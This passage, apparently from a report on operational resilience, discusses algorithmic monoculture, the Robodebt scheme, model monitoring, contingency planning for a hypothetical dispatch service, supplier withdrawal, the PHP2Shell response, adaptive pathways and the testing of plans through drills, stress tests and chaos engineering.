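| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 6.18 instead of 6.21. When the firms share a list, the second to hire takes the runner-up, and its choice is subject to the same ranking errors as the first firm's. With an independent ranking, it could spot a good candidate whom the first firm had overlooked.

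The loss in this case is only half a percent, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. The theorem therefore shows that monoculture can make decisions worse, but gives little reason to expect a large loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

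Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics overstate the danger (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). One objection is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one either way, and a candidate whom one firm ranks second may be the next firm's first choice. They accept that independent algorithms provide more information and suggest combining them into one, though they doubt whether this is practical. Their argument about jobs is weaker for loans, because lenders can reject everyone below a given score, and one faulty score could then exclude someone from the whole market.

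Financial regulators are more concerned about many firms making the same mistake at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Citron and Pasquale's account of the 2008 crisis, in which lenders' converging methods of assessing credit "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, examined banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers in October 2025 and found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring it. A bank can test its own model but can't see how many competitors use the same one, so regulators have to collect that information.

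### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments in Australia from 2015 to 2019. It used a fixed rule, not a trained model. Most of this account comes from the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The scheme took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the system treats half a year of correct payments as overpaid. The scheme raised a debt unless the person could prove otherwise, and in many cases added a 10 percent penalty.

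Officials had used the same tax data for years, but only to choose about 20,000 cases a year for staff to investigate. Robodebt identified 866,857 possible overpayments and removed most of the staff from the process. It applied the averaged figure by default to anyone who didn't reply, including people who had moved and never received the letter. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

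The government had repeated warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet leaves averaging out |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40 percent of people make contact | The scheme goes national without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 | The peak body for community services writes to the minister about false debts | Ministers defend the scheme |
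| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members set debts aside because averaging cannot prove them | Officials correct those cases and keep averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says averaging is not permissible | Nobody has the advice finalised or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The government stops relying on it in November |

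The Ombudsman also investigated and reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited this report against their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

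The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026, a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

Robodebt failed without a shock. The computers mostly applied the rule they were given, but that rule was wrong for people with irregular earnings, who are common among those who move on and off benefits. Feedback from tribunals, lawyers and the public reached officials and could have led them to correct the rule, but they did not want to change it.

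### Releasing and running a model

A service can catch many of these problems with a routine that begins before release. Staff first run a baseline check, testing the model on local records and comparing it with a simple rule. A supplier's own figures are not enough. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that one sepsis warning model scored anywhere from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the model's successor scored 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems but still raised many false alarms, and it recommends testing the model locally. A model can also pass a baseline check while doing the wrong job accurately, so someone has to confirm that its output is a lawful and sensible basis for the decision.

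Staged release limits the harm from a bad model, but wrong predictions take longer to notice than crashed computers. The invented dispatch service receives 1,200 calls a day. Suppose 4 percent are life-threatening, the current model misses 5 percent of these, and a new one would miss 10 percent. Staff would need about 150 life-threatening calls to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them would take two months if staff used the new model on one call in 20. It would take about three days, plus the wait for hospital records, if they ran the new model silently on every call while dispatchers kept using the old one. A silent run can't show how people react to the new model, so a small live stage should follow. Staged release only helps if someone studies the results of each stage before starting the next. Robodebt went from about 1,000 people in its last trial stage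 to 20,000 notices a week.

After release, staff compare predictions with outcomes. Outcomes arrive late and are often missing for some groups. Hospitals can report on patients brought in by ambulance crews, but not on callers the software ranked low and staff referred elsewhere. A nurse could phone a random sample of those callers to find out what happened to them. Managers should also track missing and late data every day, since this doesn't require waiting for outcomes.

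Before releasing a new version, managers need to set the threshold for rolling back to the previous one. The invented service misses about 17 life-threatening calls in a normal week. A limit of 28 would cause a false alarm about once in three years and would detect a doubling of the miss rate within a week 87 percent of the time. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the precise cause before changing a model, then repeating every pre-release test. A dispatch service should roll back first, since finding the cause may take weeks.

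Rolling back to an older model fixes a bad update but not drift, because the older model faces the same changed conditions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the other options as recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing the model. Often nobody is responsible for choosing among them. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* reports that many institutions have no lasting system for monitoring their AI, and calls for clear ownership and rules for stopping it.

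Withdrawing a model is possible only if staff can work without it. In the invented service, call-takers could rank calls from a printed list of questions for one shift a month. Without such practice their skills would fade, as Bainbridge warned. Managers may also cut the staff whom the manual process needs. When Robodebt's online system failed to cope, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers. (A supplier's sudden withdrawal of a model calls for a contingency plan.)

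People affected by a decision also need a way to contest it, and their complaints can reveal errors that the service's own checks miss. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them. Robodebt's designers had deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. People had to produce payslips up to five years old, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

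Even a fair appeal process can fail if officials correct only the case under appeal, so each successful appeal should prompt a search for other errors with the same cause. In the invented dispatch service, an appeal heard next week would not help someone having a stroke, so call-takers must be able to raise a call's priority immediately. A cluster of these changes would also be an early sign of a faulty model.

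Carney judges in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms since the commission protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. In October 2026, the government confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier, partly because of errors in the IT system (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*).

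### Whether more data restores control

In *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems*, Helbing (2015) argues that more data alone will not give people control of complex systems. Analysts find meaningless patterns in large datasets, tiny differences can ruin a forecast, and some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in real time. He also claims that complexity is growing faster than data volume and much faster than processing power, so central control will weaken. The essay gives no figures for this, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure complexity and data on the same scale.

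Helbing proposes a modular system with diverse parts and more local control. He also wants networks of sensors to measure the side effects of people's decisions in real time and report them to whoever is deciding. This monitoring is compatible with his objection to running everything from the centre.

Robodebt partly supports him, because officials already had the pilot results, complaints and tribunal rulings, and more data would probably have changed little while they refused to act on what they had. The case for monitoring is stronger with drift, which often leaves time to respond. The veterans' score declined over a year or more, whereas the Iberian grid collapsed in 27 seconds. In the invented dispatch service, a weekly count of missed emergencies could be enough to restore control if someone has the authority to switch the model off and the call-takers can still rank calls without it.

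## Writing a contingency plan that can be used

A contingency plan sets out in advance who decides, what people do first and how they get back to normal. Staff have no time to debate these questions if, for example, the duty manager of the invented dispatch service switches off a faulty model at three in the morning. The plan has to be short enough to follow under stress, so detailed technical instructions belong in separate checklists.

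### The parts of a plan

A plan starts with a trigger that anyone in the room can recognise, such as "no vehicle position has updated for two minutes", rather than "a serious software failure", which people could argue about. It then lists the person who may declare that the plan is in force, with deputies in case that person doesn't answer. The first actions should be the same whatever went wrong, because staff often don't know the cause yet.

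The plan then needs a fallback mode with a stated capacity, an order for restoring the parts of the service, and a way to communicate that does not depend on the failed system. Finally, it needs a condition for returning to normal. Planners easily neglect this condition, and engineers who have restored the software may regard the job as finished while callers are still waiting.

A one-page plan for the invented service, which receives 50 calls an hour, might look like this:

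| Part | Loss of the dispatch software (invented service) |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No vehicle position has updated for two minutes. |
| Who declares | The duty manager. If there is no answer in two minutes, the deputy. After two more, the senior dispatcher. |
| First actions, finished by minute 15 | Cut the software's link to the vehicle screens. Copy the last good list of crews. Hand out the cards. Give each crew its area by radio. Start phoning off-duty staff from the printed list. |
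| Fallback mode | Paper and radio: 30 calls an hour, or 40 once extra staff arrive. Life-threatening calls go first, and a nurse phones deferred callers back. |
| If the queue keeps growing | At 30 calls waiting, the neighbouring region takes up to five an hour. At 60, the regional health authority sends minor cases elsewhere. |
| Order of restoration | Telephones and radio, vehicle positions, call ranking, automatic assignment, statistics. |
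| Communication | Radio for crews, printed direct numbers for hospitals, and a recorded message asking callers to ring again only if the patient gets worse. |
| Return to normal | Positions match radio reports from ten crews, every open paper call is in the software, and the duty manager gives the order. Extra staff stay until the queue has gone. |

Fifteen minutes leaves a five-minute margin before the list of crews is too old to copy. The plan includes the recorded message because repeat calls can keep a backlog going after its cause has passed.

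Writing down the numbers lets managers see which lines of the plan do most of the work. For a four-hour outage, if extra staff arrive after one hour:

| Steps taken | Calls waiting when the software returns | Hours to clear them | Total delay in call-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 80 | 8 | 480 |
| Paper and off-duty staff | 50 | 5 | 240 |
| Paper, off-duty staff and transfers | 40 | 4 | 185 |

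The printed phone list halves the delay, but if the extra staff took three hours to arrive instead of one, the second figure would be 400. The transfers help less. They are deliberately capped at five calls an hour because a neighbour with the same workload, which could in theory take ten, would then have no spare capacity for a busy half hour of its own.

### Planning for causes or for lost capabilities

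This page covers the loss of the software, whatever the cause. A scenario plan instead follows one imagined event, such as a flood or a cyberattack, from start to finish. Scenarios help people picture an emergency and find its side effects, but a plan built on one scenario may not fit the event that happens.

The UK had such a plan before COVID-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. The Inquiry found that the strategy paid too little attention to preventing infections or to the economic and social effects of the response, and that ministers and officials virtually abandoned it when the pandemic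 came.

In the government's 2017 National Risk Register, officials estimated that pandemic flu could kill up to 750,000 people and a new infectious disease up to 100. COVID-19 was a new disease that spread on the scale of pandemic flu and killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario".

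Capability-based planning, which military planners developed for a world with no single expected enemy, starts instead from what an organisation must be able to do. The US National Preparedness Goal, for instance, lists 32 core capabilities, such as mass care and emergency communications, that are useful in many kinds of disaster. For a single service, planners can ask what it would do without each thing it depends on:

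| Lost capability in the invented service | Possible causes | Substitute | What still depends on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch software | Provider outage, faulty update, cyberattack | Paper and radio | After an attack, staff must not reconnect until the backups are known to be clean |
| Mains power | Storm, grid failure, fire | Generator | In a regional blackout, fuel deliveries may stop |
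| Telephone lines | Cut cable, failed exchange | Neighbouring control room | In a regional emergency, the neighbour is overloaded too |
| Staff | Epidemic, snow, strike | Recently retired dispatchers | In an epidemic, the shortage lasts for weeks and the substitutes may be the people most at risk |

Four short plans of this kind cover many more events than four scenarios would, but the last column shows why some scenarios are still needed. A plan for "too many patients and too few staff" would have been useful in 2020, but it would not by itself have led anyone to prepare mass testing, because testing deals with the cause. Each plan also assumes that the other three capabilities are still available, and a severe storm could remove power, telephones and staff on the same night. Managers would do well to base the plans on lost capabilities, add a line or two for causes that change the response,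 and then test all the plans together against a few scenarios that combine losses.

### When a supplier withdraws

A supplier can withdraw a capability even when nothing has broken. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required licences before the AI company Anthropic could release its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, and users in allied countries lost access without warning.

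University of Surrey researchers say the government lifted the controls on 1 July, but the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* describes the restrictions as only "partially lifted". A customer planning for the next withdrawal should not count on getting the same service back.

A dispute between a supplier and a customer can have the same effect. In February 2026, the US military faced losing an Anthropic system that it used across its operations. Anthropic considered current AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the government disagreed. techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest opinion article, argues that the military had no adequate substitute and no independent way to evaluate the system. The lack of independent evaluation makes it harder to find a substitute, because a customer who has never measured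 what a model does cannot tell whether a replacement does it well enough.

Owning a data centre building does not remove the dependency on the company that runs the servers inside it. Oxford researchers estimate that the UK hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own management software, and they or their governments could make the servers unusable.

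A substitute can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. An open-weight model is an obvious substitute because customers can download it and run it on their own machines, where the supplier cannot switch it off. But Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey point out that the US has reportedly considered restricting domestic use of Chinese open models. If it asked allies to do the same, one government could control both a country's main supply and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running advanced models locally, negotiating guarantees of access between governments, and recording the risk in national risk registers and procurement terms.

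The length of a loss matters as much as its cause. In the invented dispatch service, staff can work on paper for four hours because the queue stays small enough to clear afterwards. But the queue grows by 20 calls an hour, so three weeks on paper would in theory leave about 10,000 calls waiting. If the service rented an AI model to rank its calls, it would therefore need a substitute that let staff handle at least 50 calls an hour for as long as the loss lasted.

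Staff would also have to test that substitute on real calls beforehand and adjust its thresholds, since two models can give the same patient different scores. Suppose the rented model misses 5 percent of life-threatening calls and the substitute misses 8 percent. With 48 such calls a day, the substitute would miss about 30 more in three weeks. Managers might still prefer it to ranking calls from printed questions, but they can compare the two only if someone has measured how many calls each misses.

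### Limiting a service to gain time

In October 2026, thousands of organisations had to decide whether to switch off services that were working normally. Two unpublished flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites, could give an attacker full control of a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that reference numbers for the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release of the fixes. PHP's developers brought the release forward to 21 October.

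Until then, operators could not repair their systems, but they could disconnect them or use temporary filters. Krebs's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare put such filters in place, as firewall rules, at 03:02 UTC on 21 October. In *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to find every system running PHP, starting with those facing the internet, and to consider taking a system offline if they could not fix it immediately. Its later advice, reported in EconoTimes' *PHP Security Flaws Put Website Uptime at Risk After Dutch Shutdowns* (2026), was to consider disconnecting only if temporary protections were impossible or would take too long.

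Several governments took sites down before fixes for two PHP vulnerabilities came out, and companies including Nintendo suspended services (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). The UK ordered dozens of official sites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). Japanese banks and airlines also withdrew services.

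Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day (Constantin, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, 2026). Yet on 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. The first serious damage to become public was an attacker's takeover of 25 servers, three of them in a US government-affiliated environment, which a security firm found in activity it observed on 25 October (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026).

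By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The shutdowns probably do not explain most of the calm, because millions of sites stayed online without the fix and attackers did not take them over en masse either. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the months PHP's developers had spent quietly working with large web hosts, and also luck, since the flaws proved hard to exploit.

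Operators did not know that on 20 October and had to decide using the information they had. If a break-in would put a site out of action for 30 days, closing it for one day is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day exceeds about 3 percent. Closing was an easy choice for a council's events page but a harder one for a bank, because customers lose more from a day without payments.

The hypothetical dispatch service could not stop operating. If its software used PHP, its managers could disconnect it from the public internet and keep it running on a private network. This might stop online bookings for routine transport but would not affect emergency dispatch. Planners should look for partial shutdowns like this in advance, because finding them requires knowing which functions need which connections.

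It also requires knowing where the vulnerable software is. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the security firm Detectify, told Greig that organisations with a complete list faced "an afternoon of updates", while others were at risk from machines they had forgotten. Jardim estimated that about half of all PHP sites used versions too old to receive a fix.

The developers' own delay arose because they had no rule for settling disagreements. They had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024 and had several possible fixes, each with drawbacks. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree which drawback to accept, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this "a structural failure", blames a shortage of people as well as the decision process, and says the team is moving to majority decisions. A contingency plan has the same weakness if everyone must agree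 before anyone may activate it.

### Adaptive pathways

Some threats develop over years, and planners do not know how fast. Planners who build for the worst case now may waste money, but if they wait for certainty, they may have too little time to build anything. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed a middle course called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners list the possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. They then map which actions could follow which, choose a first step that keeps later options open, and monitor a signal to decide when to prepare the next step.

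The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London and the estuary from tidal flooding, is a well-known example. Its managers track sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators, and can bring works forward or delay them. In 2023, they moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

The signal has to trigger the next step before the present one fails. For a steady trend,

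trigger level = highest acceptable level − growth rate × time needed to prepare

Suppose managers of the invented dispatch service want to keep demand from exceeding 54 calls an hour, which is 90 percent of normal capacity. If demand grows by two calls an hour each year, and recruiting and training call-takers takes 18 months, managers should start recruiting when demand reaches 54 − 2 × 1.5 = 51 calls an hour. If demand grew by four calls an hour each year, they would need to start at 48, which the service has already passed. Managers therefore need to track how fast demand is growing as well as its current level. Shortening the training would give them more time to confirm the trend before recruiting.

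The lines for 30 and 60 waiting calls in the one-page plan apply the same idea over hours instead of years. The method suits measurable trends that move slowly compared with the response. It gives little protection against an abrupt shift, and keeping options open has drawbacks, such as leaving land empty for a future flood barrier. The method also depends on people acting when the signal arrives. A future manager with a tight budget may find it easier to move the trigger than to pay for the next step, so whoever adopts the plan should decide in advance who has to justify a change to the trigger.

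### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke doubts that many plans for large disasters could work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he called them "fantasy documents". He argues that organisations come under pressure to show that they can control a danger even when nobody has the knowledge or experience to do so, and that the plans they produce mainly reassure regulators, the public and often the planners themselves. In his account, planners may sincerely believe in these plans, partly because they treat the unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. US civil defence planners, for example, compared nuclear war with conventional bombing and natural disasters.

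One of his cases is the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. The companies that ran the oil terminal there had promised to reach a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, their response barge was out of service and took more than twelve hours to arrive, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Another case is the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. The county government decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to help plan one, so the electricity company wrote a plan that its own employees would carry out.

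Clarke chose dangers that people had little or no experience of, and his argument is strongest for those. It applies much less to a hospital's plan for a power cut, which staff can compare with power cuts they remember. The UK's pandemic strategy falls between these cases. Officials had real experience of flu, but they extended it to pandemics in general, much as Clarke describes.

Defenders of planning reply that it produces more than a written plan. Disaster researchers such as E. L. Quarantelli have long treated planning as a continuing process in which people learn what other organisations can do and whom to call. New York's emergency operations centre was in a building that collapsed on 11 September 2001, so the city could not follow any plan that relied on it. Staff set up a new centre on a Hudson River pier within days. It helped that they had been about to hold an exercise there.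 The PHP developers could not keep to their timetable either, but the fixes were nearly ready and the large hosts already knew about the flaws.

The reply is convincing for planning that brings together the people who will respond. It does not rescue a plan that a consultant wrote alone and a board approved without discussion, since nobody met anyone or learned anything. Relationships also fade as people change jobs. Several signs help to tell the two kinds of plan apart:

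| Question | Sign of a fantasy document | Sign of a usable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | People who will not have to carry it out | Dispatchers, crews and the neighbours whose help it requires |
| Where will the resources come from? | Planners assume that vehicles and staff will be available | Someone has counted them and checked that no other plan relies on the same ones |
| What will go wrong even if it works? | Nothing, on paper | Planners state the shortfall, such as 20 calls an hour |
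| What experience is it based on? | A familiar event, scaled up | A familiar event, with a note of where the comparison fails |
| When did it last change? | Before an inspection | After an incident or a change of supplier |

No single sign is decisive, because a plan demanded by a regulator can still be a good one. The question about resources is the easiest to answer. In the invented dispatch service, a manager could ring the first ten numbers on the printed staff list this evening. If nobody answers, the service should expect a four-hour outage to cause closer to 480 call-hours of delay than 240.

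## Testing the design and the plan

Ringing ten numbers on the staff list tests one line of the dispatch service's plan in a few minutes. Testing the rest takes more time and money. People can talk the plan through, carry it out, model it, or break part of the running system to see what happens.

| Test | Procedure | Main cost | Pass criterion | How people game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | A facilitator reveals a scenario in stages and participants say what they would do | A few hours of senior staff time | Often none, though organisers can require set decisions by set times | Participants assume that help will arrive, and organisers avoid awkward questions |
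| Live drill | Staff carry out the plan with real equipment | Extra staff, disruption and some danger | Staff finish set actions within set times | Managers give notice and roster their best people |
| Stress test | Analysts put a severe scenario through a model of the organisation | Data, specialists and months of work | Losses or delays stay within a limit | The organisation adjusts its books or its model to suit the known scenario |
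| Fault injection | Engineers deliberately break part of a running system | Engineering time and the risk of a real outage | Service measures stay in their normal range | Engineers inject only faults they know the system survives |

A discussion exercise, or tabletop, is good at exposing disagreements. For example, if a facilitator tells managers of the invented dispatch service that the software has stopped and the neighbouring region is refusing calls, the managers may discover that each thought another had agreed the transfers. Testing whether staff can hand out the cards and brief the crews in eight minutes requires a live drill, because participants in a tabletop only describe those steps.

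Managers can estimate how much a live drill delays callers. A 15-minute drill on paper causes just under two call-hours of delay, and an hour-long drill causes 30. Monthly 15-minute drills would cause about 22 call-hours of delay a year, compared with 480 for one four-hour outage. But 15 minutes is too short to show whether off-duty staff turn up or how dispatchers cope with a long queue. A second team could test both by working on paper alongside the software once a year, which delays nobody but needs more people.

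Some live tests are dangerous. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. Operators had disabled some safety systems to run the test.

### Stress tests of banks

In a bank stress test, a regulator describes a severe recession, and analysts estimate each bank's losses and income during it. A bank passes if its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, stays above a minimum share of its risk-weighted assets. In its June 2025 test, the US Federal Reserve assumed that unemployment would reach 10 percent and house prices would fall by a third. It estimated that the 22 banks tested would lose about $550 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 13.4 percent to a low of 11.6 percent. The minimum was 4.5 percent, and all the banks passed.

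The result of a stress test depends heavily on the scenario. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European bank stress test of July 2011 with a capital ratio of 10.4 percent in the bad scenario, against a pass mark of 5 percent. Governments had to rescue it that October. The test had given little weight to the losses on government debt that investors were worried about.

Testing banks one at a time also misses the losses they can cause one another. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *Vulnerable Banks*, modelled banks that sell assets after a loss, which pushes down prices and causes losses at other banks with similar holdings. In an invented example, ten banks each hold £100 billion of the same bonds and have £5 billion of capital, and each plans to raise cash in a crisis by selling £10 billion of bonds. If one bank's sale lowers the price by 0.2 percent, it loses £0.18 billion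 on the bonds it keeps, and its plan would look sound in a test of that bank alone. If all ten sell and the price falls by 2 percent, each loses £1.8 billion, more than a third of its capital.

Something like this happened in Britain in September 2022. Funds that managed pension schemes' investments had to sell government bonds to meet demands for cash, the sales lowered prices, and lower prices led to more demands. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds.

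The Bank then ran its system-wide exploratory scenario and published the results in November 2024. About 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses, described how they would respond to a ten-day market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect of their answers and gave them a revised scenario in a further round. Some funds had been counting on loans that the banks said they would not make, a mismatch that no test of a single firm could have found. The exercise also indicated that the market for sterling corporate bonds could seize up, while the government bond market would keep working. The method's weakness is that firms only said what they would do, with no money at stake, as in a discussion exercise.

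### Fault injection

Software engineers call deliberate fault injection "chaos engineering". The video company Netflix made it popular with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016) describes the procedure. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, which at Netflix is the number of people starting a video each second. They predict that this measure will remain steady through a particular fault, cause the fault for a small share of users, and stop the test if the measure changes.

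A small experiment protects customers but can miss an overload that appears only at full scale. For example, the server that receives 80 requests a second and can handle 100 gets stuck when every user retries twice. If engineers make only 1 percent of requests fail, the retries raise the load to 81.6 a second, which the server can handle. AWS's collapse in October 2025 was a full-scale overload of this kind, so a small experiment could easily have missed it. Engineers need a full-scale copy of the system with simulated traffic, or a model of the queue, to find such a fault.

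Engineers also test only the faults they think of. Facebook regularly took whole data centres offline to practise recovery. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected all of its data centres from one another, and its services were down for about six hours. The company had never rehearsed losing the entire network, although it said the smaller drills helped engineers restore services without overloading its systems.

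### What a clean record proves

Suppose staff at the invented dispatch service have completed 30 independent drills without a failure. If the plan fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. Setting this to 5 percent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5 percent

A plan that fails almost one time in ten would produce a record this good one time in 20, so the managers cannot rule out that failure rate at 95 percent confidence. After *n* drills without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level is about 3/*n*.

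| Clean drills in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2½ years |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 years |

A single failure in the 30 drills would raise the limit to about 15 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real emergencies and do not merely repeat one another. If the same day shift ran three scenarios ten times each, and the repeats added nothing new, the record would count as only three drills. The limit would then be 63 percent, and it would apply only to the day shift. Over 25 years the software, the staff and the supplier would also change, so the oldest drills would have tested a service that no longer exists.

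Managers can learn more from each drill by recording how long the switch to paper takes. In the invented service, the list of crews is too old to copy after 20 minutes. If the switch takes 14 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three, and the times follow a bell curve, about one switch in 44 will exceed the limit. Ten drills in a row would all pass about four times in five, so managers who recorded only passes and failures would probably miss the problem. Engineers can test the parts of the plan that need no people many more times. They could cut the position feed to a spare copy of the software 300 times in a day, under different loads, and check that the two-minute alarm sounds each time.

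### Whether exercises improve real responses

The best evidence on whether practice helps comes from emergencies common enough for researchers to count the outcomes, such as shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Draycott and colleagues (2008) compared births at a Bristol hospital before and after staff began practising for it on a mannequin. Among births with shoulder dystocia, the share of babies injured fell from 9.3 to 2.3 percent. Other improvements at the hospital could explain the fall, but a randomised trial found a similar effect. Fransen and colleagues (2017) assigned 24 Dutch maternity units either to a day of simulated emergencies or to no extra training, then followed more than 28,000 births. Injuries from shoulder dystocia were about half as common in the trained units, but the trial's main outcome, which combined several complications, did not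 differ between the groups. Practice seems to help with the specific thing people practise, and there is less evidence of a general benefit.

The way people practise can also affect how well they handle surprises. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) put 18 airline pilots through emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when events unfolded as in their regular tests, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had trained on varied, unpredictable faults handled a surprise better than pilots whose sessions followed a pattern. Both studies were small and took place in simulators, but they are a good reason to leave some drills unannounced.

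The evidence that training and exercises improve disaster response is weak. Hsu and colleagues (2004) found 21 studies of training hospital staff for mass-casualty incidents and judged them too poor to support firm conclusions. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) found that studies of health emergency exercises mostly measured what participants learned or how confident they felt, and seldom how they performed in a real emergency. An easy exercise can raise confidence without improving performance. Organisations that exercise often may also be better run, so comparing them with organisations that exercise less is weak evidence that exercises work.

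*The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* cites a 2018 World Health Organization survey in which 42 of 104 countries had exercised their pandemic flu plans in the previous five years. Of those 42, 86 percent had used tabletop exercises, the cheapest kind of test.

### Two British pandemic exercises

In October 2016, a little over three years before COVID-19 arrived, the UK government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic for three days in Exercise Cygnus. The government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* found that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and listed 22 detailed lessons.

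The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that ministers accepted all 22 recommendations and that work on every one had gone forward. Evidence before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry put the number completed when the pandemic struck at eight. Both statements can be true, because work can go forward for years without finishing. Some of it stopped when officials moved to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. The UK government (2026), in its plan for carrying out a new pandemic strategy in England, describes where several of the same subjects stand now:

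| Lesson from 2016 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Write a single description of how government and responders would work together | The Cabinet Office wrote a new one for central government in 2025 |
| Prepare emergency legislation | A draft flu bill became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, but lacked some of the powers needed |
| Understand how the public would react | Officials were still building the evidence in 2026 |
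| Make it clear how protective equipment would reach social care | In 2025, participants in another exercise again stressed the need to agree who gets equipment first |

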